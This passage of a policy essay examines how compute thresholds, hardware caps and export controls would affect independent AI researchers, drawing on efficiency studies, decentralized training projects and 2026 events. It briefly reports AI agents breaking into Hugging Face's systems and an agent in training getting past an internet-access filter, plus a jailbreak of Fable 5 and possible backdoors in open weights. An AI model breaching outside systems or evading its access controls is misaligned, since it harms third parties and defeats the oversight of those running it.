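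With chips running at 40% of peak speed, a developer that wanted to finish training within 100 days would need about 2,900 H100s to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 29,000 to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. Satellites can usually find a data centre large enough for the American threshold. A training run at the European threshold could fit in a building that is much harder to spot, although a company that wants to sell its model has to announce it anyway.

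The threshold laws thus exempt nearly all independent researchers by design, including those who receive no formal exemption. Larger academic projects come closer. Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. A standard rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six, which gives

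6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is more than half of the European threshold. A small firm could also cross it with enough money. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

Much smaller groups can reach the lower thresholds. Eight H100s running for a year would just reach the EU's 10²³ mark for general-purpose models, and would have reached the threshold for biological models in Biden's order. A legislature can extend a compute rule to small laboratories by lowering the threshold, but it would then have to enforce the rule on clusters that nobody can detect.

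### When someone modifies an existing model

Independent researchers more often fine-tune an open-weight model than train a large one from scratch. A law with a computing threshold may cover them if it requires them to count the computing used to train the original model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A group with eight H100s would need more than 30 years to do that much fine-tuning.

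The Illinois wording is less clear. The computing total for a frontier model includes the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company released the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a hobbyist who fine-tuned it for an afternoon might seem to have produced a frontier model. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who trains such a model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The natural reading is that the hobbyist would be a frontier developer only if his own computing exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

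California's definition of a frontier model raises a similar question because it also counts later fine-tuning. The problem is small for now because only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If companies release the weights of some of these models, independent researchers will want a clear answer from regulators.

### Who slowed industrial AI in 2026

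A government can also slow AI companies by restricting the infrastructure they need. In 2026 Texas paused approvals for connecting data centres to its electricity grid. Officials could do this without deciding whether any AI model was dangerous. A 2025 state law had already set special connection rules for customers drawing 75 megawatts or more, about 7,500 times as much as a server with eight H100s. A company can respond by building its own power plant or choosing another state, so a grid pause delays some projects without setting a limit on AI.

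AI companies paused some training themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models in September, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access. Anthropic also had security incidents and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

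In these cases company managers had to act, and they could act quickly because they controlled the machines. They could also decide when to restart. The pauses show that stopping large training runs is technically simple, but they are weak evidence that companies would stop for long if a competitor kept going. No manager could have ordered thousands of unconnected researchers to stop.

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare for a broader slowdown. They wanted it to build the capacity, through international coordination, to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems work on improving AI. A report by IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying such measures. Washington and other governments would have to act on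 the letter for it to slow any research.

### Objections and replies

Training computation is a poor measure of danger, since a small model built to design toxins could be more harmful than a huge one that writes advertisements. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas a developer can estimate the number of training operations.

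A computing threshold is more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which to ban. It also gives independent researchers certainty, because they can tell from their hardware that they are far below it. A law based on capabilities might catch more of the dangerous small models, but every small developer would then have to test for those capabilities or guess whether the law applied. The EU uses both methods, setting a fixed threshold but keeping the power to add models below it.

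A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated. Algorithmic progress may eventually let developers train dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold. Companies also keep buying more chips, so a threshold that covers a handful of models today may cover hundreds in a few years, many of them unremarkable by then.

Lawmakers can revise compute thresholds. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new Act, and the agency in charge in Illinois must report by January 2029 on whether the legislature should change the law. But revision solves only part of the problem, because while raising a threshold spares harmless models, lowering it to keep up with better algorithms extends the rules to smaller organisations and eventually to hardware that authorities cannot find. Proposals to ban large training runs outright already set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP,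 a thousandfold difference, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

A third objection is that investment can move abroad. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* raised this in 2023 against a proposed six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. It warned that an American pause would not bind other countries and would leave the United States behind. Scher and colleagues want a worldwide halt, but they agree that acting alone would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

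Disclosure laws are harder to escape than a pause because they depend on where a company has users as well as where it trains. Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose frontier models people in those states can use. The EU also regulates foreign companies that offer models on its market. A company could avoid these rules by giving up some of the world's richest customers, but few would do that to save the cost of an audit. A company might think a ban on training was worth escaping, in which case other governments would have to cooperate or deny it chips.

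Brookings also argued that violations of a pause would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower, since computing power is easy to obtain and has countless lawful uses. Given the later work on satellite images and sales records, this is too pessimistic for data centres with tens of thousands of chips, but it is still a fair objection to a rule for small clusters. Even after finding a large site, inspectors would still need to determine whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

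## How much AI research can be done with little computing power

A hardware limit stops only research that needs more hardware than it allows. Barnett's 2025 study, which advocates of restricting research often cite, suggests that many recent inventions needed very little hardware. However, companies made most of these inventions, and other researchers have since argued that small experiments can miss the most important ideas.

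### What 36 inventions needed

Barnett began with two open-weight models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because their developers had described the training in detail. He listed the methods used in the models, including those inherited from earlier versions, and found 36 innovations in pre-training, the long first stage of training. For each innovation, he estimated the number of operations needed to train every model in the original paper and added them up. He recorded the speed of the hardware separately and got some figures by writing to the researchers.

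The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its inventors at Google used one machine with eight chips from 2016, which together were only slightly faster than one RTX 3090 gaming card. The table gives this and other examples from Barnett's list, with hardware speeds converted to H100-equivalents.

| Innovation | Year | Inventors | FLOP | H100-equivalents |
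|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits words into tokens) | 2015 | University | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Company | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| AdamW (a rule for adjusting weights) | 2017 | University | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| FlashAttention (saves memory and time) | 2022 | University | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (shares training data structures among chips) | 2019 | Company | Negligible | 50 |
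| PTD-P (splits one model across many chips) | 2021 | Company | Negligible | 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (balance model size and data) | 2022 | Company | 10²³ | Not stated |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Company | 4 × 10²³ | Not stated |

Barnett then tested two caps, each of which would have ruled out about half of the innovations. One limited total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the other limited hardware to eight H100 GPUs. In his table, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform in about four days.

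The cap on operations and the cap on hardware would have stopped different work. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so nobody had to train a full model to check them. But some of the nine were methods for coordinating hundreds of chips, and their inventors needed that many to test them. Only 11 innovations would clearly have fit under both caps, set at 10²¹ FLOP and eight H100s.

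The result for hardware is less certain than the one for operations, because only 23 of the 36 entries give a hardware speed. Of those, 14 fit within eight H100s. Twelve of the 13 entries without a speed used more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so many of them probably relied on large clusters. If all 12 did, the share that fits under the cap would fall to about 40%.

Requirements are also growing. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware used rose by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Chip speed per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap of eight chips would have allowed half of past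 innovations but might allow far fewer future ones.

Some of the study's gaps make caps look weaker than they would be. Barnett did not count the many failed experiments that papers leave out, or the larger-scale repeats that other teams often run before anyone trusts a result. Other gaps have the opposite effect. Researchers with plentiful computing had no reason to economise, and under a cap they could run fewer tests, stop poor ones early or leave their machines on for longer. Barnett also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything that happens after pre-training.

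Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He still thinks progress can be managed, and suggests combining caps with other measures, such as laws on research.

### Who made the small experiments

Barnett's appendix labels 29 of the 36 innovations as industrial, seven as academic and none as the work of an independent group. Even among the 14 that fit within eight H100s, companies produced nine and universities five. The Transformer needed little hardware by today's standards, but its inventors had Google's salaries, colleagues and data. Two of the seven academic innovations would have exceeded a cap. One, a method for handling long texts, used hardware equal to 400 H100s. The other, a study of training data, took more than 10²³ FLOP.

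The count probably understates what outsiders contribute. "Industry" includes firms much smaller than Google. Zhuiyi Technology, a software firm in Shenzhen, invented rotary position embedding, which gives a model the position of each word in a text. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it. Its inventors needed about as much computing speed as one H100 provides. Developers are also more likely to cite their own colleagues. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3.

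Barnett's catalogue lists a method from Meta, whose researchers used about 10²² FLOP, but omits YaRN, a related method that grew out of hobbyists' work. After the hobbyist kaiokendev posted his method for Llama in 2023, an improved version was published on Reddit by another enthusiast, who then worked on YaRN with people from the start-up Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend the amount of text that DeepSeek-V3 can take in at once to 128,000 tokens.

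YaRN shows that an idea can pass from a hobbyist to a leading model within about eighteen months. The work also depended on Meta training the Llama models and releasing their weights. A cap that stopped Meta from training Llama would also have stopped kaiokendev's work, even with no rule about what he did at home.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Scher cites engineers who say many ideas that look good in a small experiment disappoint in a large one. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that two of the most valuable advances since 2012 save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones.

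Researchers tried to explain an estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements each cut the computing required by less than half. Together, the improvements, including the Transformer design itself, made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for advances left out of the experiments, such as better training data, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

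Gundlach and colleagues then varied the size of the experiments. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the computing that an LSTM needed to reach an easy target, and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to about 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, they estimated that the change to early Transformers gave a roughly 350-fold gain in efficiency. A better balance between model size and training data, the subject of the Chinchilla study, multiplied that gain by another 3.7. These two advances account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

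The Transformer is therefore both Barnett's best example of an invention that took little computing power and Gundlach's best example of one that needs scale. It beat its rivals on the small machine its inventors used, so they could have published under a cap of eight H100s. But nobody could have learned under that cap how much its advantage would grow with scale. The Chinchilla study would have been harder still, because its experiments would have taken eight H100s about a year. Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable methods may look worse than existing ones in small tests, in which case a researcher with only a few chips would discard them.

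The experiments behind the 2023 estimate were small. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate depends on a trend continuing through a further 100,000-fold increase in computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolation heroic and says the project had too little computing power. The direction of the result is believable, because other work has also found that Transformers improve faster with size, but the factor of 350 could be far off.

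A cap might also change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggests this may be because companies kept making their runs larger. Researchers design methods for the hardware they expect people to use. Barnett similarly thinks strong caps could lead them to invent methods that suit small machines, which a government imposing a cap would not want.

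Research on training data may need little computing power. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from different years with public collections of text, and trained small models on each combination. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, or about seven hours on one H100, using the 2025 data instead of the 2019 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12. Changes to the model and its training cut it by a factor of only 3.7. Much of the better data came from stricter filtering of the same web pages. Patel and Han warn that filtering may help small models more than large ones, because a large model can learn something useful even from poor text. Their result is therefore weak evidence about frontier models, but good evidence that a person with one chip can still find ways to train small models with less compute.

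### How fast computing needs are falling

The familiar factor of three a year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It is the rate at which the computing power needed in pre-training to predict text equally well fell. The other estimates in use measure somewhat different things.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests of ability into one scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Their main estimate is that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about six a year. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing test score falls. He did this by tracking the smallest training run that could match each score, using models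 from 2023 to 2025. The median across scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave about 60.

Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The time until it takes only 10²³ is

ln 10 ÷ ln (yearly factor),

which is 2.1 years at a factor of three and 1.3 years at a factor of six. The next table adds the slower rates from the small-scale studies.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it measures | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP |
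|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Training for easy tests, with public methods and data, in very small runs | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Training compared with an LSTM, extrapolated to larger runs | 3.1 years |
| 2024 study | 3 | Pre-training to predict text equally well | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | Training for a given level on combined tests | 1.3 years |
| Scher, median | 16 | Smallest training run that matches a given score | 10 months |
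| Scher, weighted average | 60 | Smallest training run that matches a given score | 7 months |

Eight H100s can perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, so the capability in the example would come within reach of a small laboratory. A capability that now requires 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's main threshold, would take twice as long to fall to that level: 4.2 years if the compute required shrinks by a factor of three each year, or 2.6 years if it shrinks by a factor of six.

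Scher's rates are the most relevant to someone worried about a dangerous model spreading after a company has built it, but they are also the least certain. His results for individual scores ranged from a factor of 2 a year to nearly 30,000. A critic commenting on Scher's post suggested that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the high average. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44, with the median unchanged at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Scher's overall guess was a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's newsletter gave a guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50.

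Copying can be much faster than invention because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example in the newsletter, kept 97% of the ability of the model it imitated and took about 3% as much computing to train. But somebody must train the larger model first. If governments stopped large training runs, distillation would continue to reduce the computing needed for existing capabilities, but could not by itself give a small laboratory abilities that no larger model had.

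Secrecy could slow small laboratories too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets would eventually catch up, as long as at least some progress in methods is shared. Companies increasingly keep their methods secret, so open publication by universities and volunteers may matter more to small developers than to the companies.

The most advanced models will keep improving unless something stops them. Training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A group with a fixed set of chips can therefore fall further behind the leaders even as it needs less computation to match last year's models. This gap matters little if the concern is whether a model reaches a fixed level of danger, such as being able to help design a pathogen.

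### Models that run at home

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A hardware cap that prevented training could therefore still let people use, test and modify existing models.

Many of those models fit on home computers. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, less than an RTX 3090 has. According to Epoch AI, it took about as much computing to train as GPT-3, OpenAI's best model of 2020, and does much better on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and needed a server with several data-centre chips to run.

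In Scher's dataset, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, was the first model to reach a certain band on an index of ten tests, in July 2024. Within a year, a version of LG's EXAONE 4.0 with only 1.2 billion weights, small enough to fit on almost any recent laptop, had reached the same band. A model that small may owe its score to training on similar questions, so the score is weak evidence that it could replace the larger model in ordinary use.

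The best open models are still too big for one gaming card. Their weights take up about a terabyte, Barnett notes, and a card with 24 gigabytes holds about a fortieth of that. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes, so their owner would still need to compress the model or keep part of it in slower memory. A government could therefore restrict the use of these models by capping memory as well as speed. Such a cap would hinder independent researchers who want to examine the strongest open models for faults.

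### Training spread over the internet

People who each own a few chips can also pool them. The obstacle is slow communication, because chips training a model together normally exchange updates constantly, over data-centre cables that are much faster than a home internet connection. With ordinary methods and a home connection, training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

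A method called DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. They can also send compressed versions of only the largest changes and save the rest for later. Training across eight sites this way wastes about a third of the computing, and by a simple extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre.

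The next table shows three of the main projects. The computing totals follow from the numbers of weights and tokens.

| Model | Weights | Training text | FLOP | Participants' hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites, 112 H100s in all |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²³ | At least eight B200s each |
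| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose training anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. A program scored each participant's updates by checking whether they improved the model, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain. The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had seen nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. This is an achievement for strangers working together over the internet, but Meta had reached a similar level almost three years earlier, in 2023.

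Participation was also limited to people with a server of eight B200s, newer Nvidia chips that together are about as fast as 18 H100s. A cap at eight H100s would have excluded every participant.

Pluralis-8B is a harder case for a regulator. Its developers split the model among the participants, so no machine had to hold all of it, as *Agora* (2026) explains. This weakens a cap on memory. The run lasted 40 days and used only as much computing as eight H100s could do in about three months, but most contributors were using gaming cards that an eight-H100 cap would allow. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a similar but smaller volunteer project that had earlier finished in 22 days on consumer hardware, when a server with eight older data-centre chips would have needed more than three months.

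At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest finished projects of this kind had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models, though their computing had been growing by a factor of 20 a year. It doubted that they would catch up this decade, because few people would contribute enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had the largest network of this kind. At its peak it could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's main threshold. Volunteers joined it to help with research on diseases, including Covid. A banned AI project would struggle to recruit as many people openly and could hardly do so in secret.

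### AI agents as researchers

A researcher with one machine is limited by time as well as hardware, and AI agents could ease the time limit. In late 2024 METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, gave agents and human experts the same seven problems in AI research engineering, on machines with at most eight H100 GPUs. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours. Newer agents can work for much longer without help, so the 32-hour result is probably out of date.

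Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a simpler arrangement in March 2026. His program autoresearch lets an agent edit the training code of a small language model, train it for five minutes on one GPU, and keep the change if the model improves. In about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also improved a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 on eight H100 GPUs from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

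That 11% saving equals five or six weeks of progress at a rate of threefold a year. It applied to one small model, and most of the changes adjusted settings that a patient person could have tried by hand. The agent found nothing comparable to the Transformer. But agents are well suited to short trials with a clear score, and such trials need no more hardware than a hobbyist may already own. The agent itself ran on a company's servers, so a government could ask that company to refuse such work. That would limit the research only until open-weight models that run at home can do it equally well.

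Barnett's later paper treats the automation of AI research as a turning point, because a model that can do this research could produce rapid algorithmic progress merely by running. A cap would then have to cover the small clusters that run models as well as the large ones that train them. Gundlach's result is a reason to expect slower progress. An agent with one GPU can test thousands of ideas, but it can't tell which of them would save the most computing power in a training run a million times larger.

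### What a cap would slow

A cap at eight H100s would most slow work on coordinating many chips, studies of how models change with size, and the final tests that persuade a developer to use a new idea in an expensive model. Companies do most of this work. The cap would also end the training of large new models, which would cut off the supply of open weights and of stronger models to distil.

Much of the work on data filtering, tokenisation, optimisers and fine-tuning could continue under a limit on computing power, as could most research on how existing models behave. For some years, small groups could keep reducing the computing power needed for known capabilities, and some would link their machines over the internet. Over time they would probably find fewer large improvements, because nobody could check which ideas worked at scale.

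The cap itself would hardly affect most independent researchers, since few academics have as much hardware as eight H100s. To restrict them directly, a government would have to set the cap much lower. A cap of one H100 would start to affect ordinary university work, because the typical language-processing paper of 2025 used slightly more than that. Seven of the 23 innovations whose hardware is known, including the Transformer, would still have been possible under that lower cap.

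## American and Chinese export controls on AI models and research

Export controls limit whom researchers can share their results with, not which experiments they can run, as a hardware cap does. They can apply to one person emailing a file as well as to a company shipping chips, but the United States and China do not restrict most published research. In 2026 the American government used export controls to cut foreigners off from two commercial AI models, and China proposed requiring licences to send its strongest models abroad.

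### When sharing knowledge counts as an export

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods, software and technology, many of which also have military uses. "Technology" here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, whether it is written down or only known to an engineer. A person exports it by sending it abroad or by revealing it to a foreign national inside the United States. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export, because the law treats the disclosure as a shipment to the foreign national's own country. An engineer in Texas who explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague has exported it to China, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States or has asylum there.

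Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on the item, the country and the recipient. Most AI software and training methods aren't on the department's list of controlled items. The first control specifically for AI software, issued in January 2020, covered only certain programs that train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. A researcher can usually share an unlisted method with a foreign colleague even before publishing it, unless the colleague is in an embargoed country or works for an organisation on the department's Entity List, a blacklist that includes several Chinese universities and AI companies.

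Researchers get more protection from two exclusions:

- **Published information.** The regulations do not apply to information or software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers a draft that an author sends to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it.
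- **Fundamental research.** The regulations also exclude what researchers learn during work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, provided that they intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons.

The second exclusion follows a policy that President Reagan adopted in 1985. Under his directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any that it needed to keep secret.

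A university can lose the fundamental research exclusion by signing a contract that lets a sponsor veto publication. The results may then become subject to export controls, though the contract can allow the sponsor a short review to remove its trade secrets. The exclusion covers only the results of the research. If a company lends a professor a controlled design, his plan to publish the work he and a foreign student do with it doesn't permit him to show the student the design.

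John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for a similar mistake. He let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the stricter rules for military technology, and a judge sentenced him to four years. Under the civilian rules, a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

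### What a researcher can post

These rules therefore do not apply to a paper on training methods once it is public, and usually do not apply while the authors are writing it. Published source code is also exempt, apart from the special rules on encryption and files for making guns. The same reasoning covers model weights that anyone can download. It is less clear whether it covers weights offered only to approved applicants, because recipients may not be free to pass them on.

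Researchers do not always trust the exclusions. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE, the engineering society that had received a warning about encryption papers in 1977, then barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and the society lifted the ban within a week, after the department confirmed that the rules allowed peer review. The IEEE is a large organisation with its own lawyers, yet it restricted its members more than the law required, and small research groups are less able to pay for legal advice.

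American export law restricts researchers who publish their work less than it restricts those who keep it secret. University groups and volunteer collectives benefit because their findings are mostly public, but a company that keeps its methods private cannot use either exclusion. This is the opposite of what someone worried about algorithmic progress would want. An engineer may need a licence to tell one foreign colleague about a controlled method, but he can publish it to everyone without one if his employer agrees.

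### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, during its last full week, President Biden's administration tried to control model weights directly through its AI Diffusion rule. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also created a new category of controlled technology for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, though companies based in the United States and 18 friendly countries could have used an exception. The rule also covered models that foreigners trained abroad on controlled American chips.

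The rule excluded open-weight models because officials judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, had taken more computing to train than any other open-weight model, but it had used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the threshold. The rule also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model. If somebody had released a stronger open model, closed models less powerful than it would no longer have needed a licence.

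Under the rule, a company would therefore have needed permission to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them publicly for the whole world. This gap mattered little while companies had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed. Closing the gap would have meant licensing publication, which raises the First Amendment problems that the government faced in the encryption cases. The rule posed no threat to independent researchers, because their own training runs fall far below the threshold.

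Nobody ever had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to begin, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it called burdensome and bad for innovation. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that China's ministries nevertheless chose the same number in their own proposal in October 2026.

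### Senator Hawley's bill on AI ties with China

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wanted a much broader ban. In late January 2025, days after the success of a cheap model from DeepSeek had caused American technology shares to fall sharply, he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have forbidden Americans to:

1. import AI technology or intellectual property developed in China;
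2. export American AI technology or intellectual property to China;
3. do AI research in China, or work on it with Chinese organisations that met a broad definition of an "entity of concern";
4. invest in such organisations if they did AI research.

Under the bill, anyone who deliberately broke the trade bans could have faced the ordinary penalties for export crimes, including up to 20 years in prison. For breaking the bans on research and investment, the bill set fines of up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company. A company could also have lost federal contracts and grants.

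Unlike the weights rule, the bill had no computing threshold, so it could have applied even to a hobbyist with a gaming card. A student who wrote a paper with a colleague at a Chinese university could have broken the third ban. Critics warned that the first ban could make it a crime to download DeepSeek's model, since the bill had no express exemption for open-source software or published research, though a court might have read "import" more narrowly.

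The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and appears to have gone no further. Unless passed, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A large company could comply with such a law by closing its Beijing laboratory and having its lawyers review every download, but independent researchers would have to give up joint work with China, which supplies most of the strong open-weight models.

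### The June 2026 order against two models

The Trump administration had withdrawn a general rule on model weights, but in June 2026 it restricted two specific models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a smaller group. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic turned both models off for all customers. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

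Anthropic said the letter did not explain the danger in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that would let people use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. It had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method and did not think this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Two days earlier, it had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models, so outsiders had some reason to wonder whether security was the only motive. The department's chief information officer publicly supported the order.

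National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order also departed from the Commerce Department's earlier treatment of online software. In advisory opinions since 2009, officials had generally accepted that a company does not export a program by letting foreign customers use it on the company's own computers. Foreign users of Fable 5 received only its answers, never its weights. The order therefore controlled use of the model rather than possession of its weights, which the 2025 rule had controlled.

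The order was addressed only to Anthropic, but it affected independent researchers everywhere. To cut off only foreign users, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every user, including people who reached the model through another firm's software, so it chose to cut off Americans too. Anyone outside the company who was testing Fable 5 for faults had to stop that evening.

Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, in September, so the suspension did not keep this kind of model off the market permanently. Dawn reported in July that OpenAI had agreed to let the government approve every customer for its new model, GPT-5.6. A customer list drawn up for officials will probably favour established companies over individuals with no institution to vouch for them.

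### The argument over Chinese open-weight models

The June order made open-weight models more attractive, because no government could turn them off. The founder of a small music company told Dawn that losing Fable had made him see open models as a serious alternative. Around the same time, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that came close to the best American ones on several tests. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Most of that fall must have come before the order, and Dawn notes that rising prices for closed models had already been driving customers away.

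In July, people in Washington argued over whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models, and opponents of a ban published open letters. Supporters of a ban worry about sabotage and about helping Chinese companies win customers. People who use the models reply that a Chinese developer can't see what they do with a copy on their own hardware. This addresses the fear of spying, but a developer could still have trained hidden faults into the weights. Independent researchers are well placed to look for such faults if they can lawfully have a copy.

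A ban would also deprive independent researchers of many of the models they use. Stanford researcher Graham Webster writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Chinese laboratories provide nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models. Nvidia launched an alliance that month to promote open tools for AI security, arguing that defenders need systems they can inspect and run themselves. Shivam (2026) adds in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, because people who run them buy chips.

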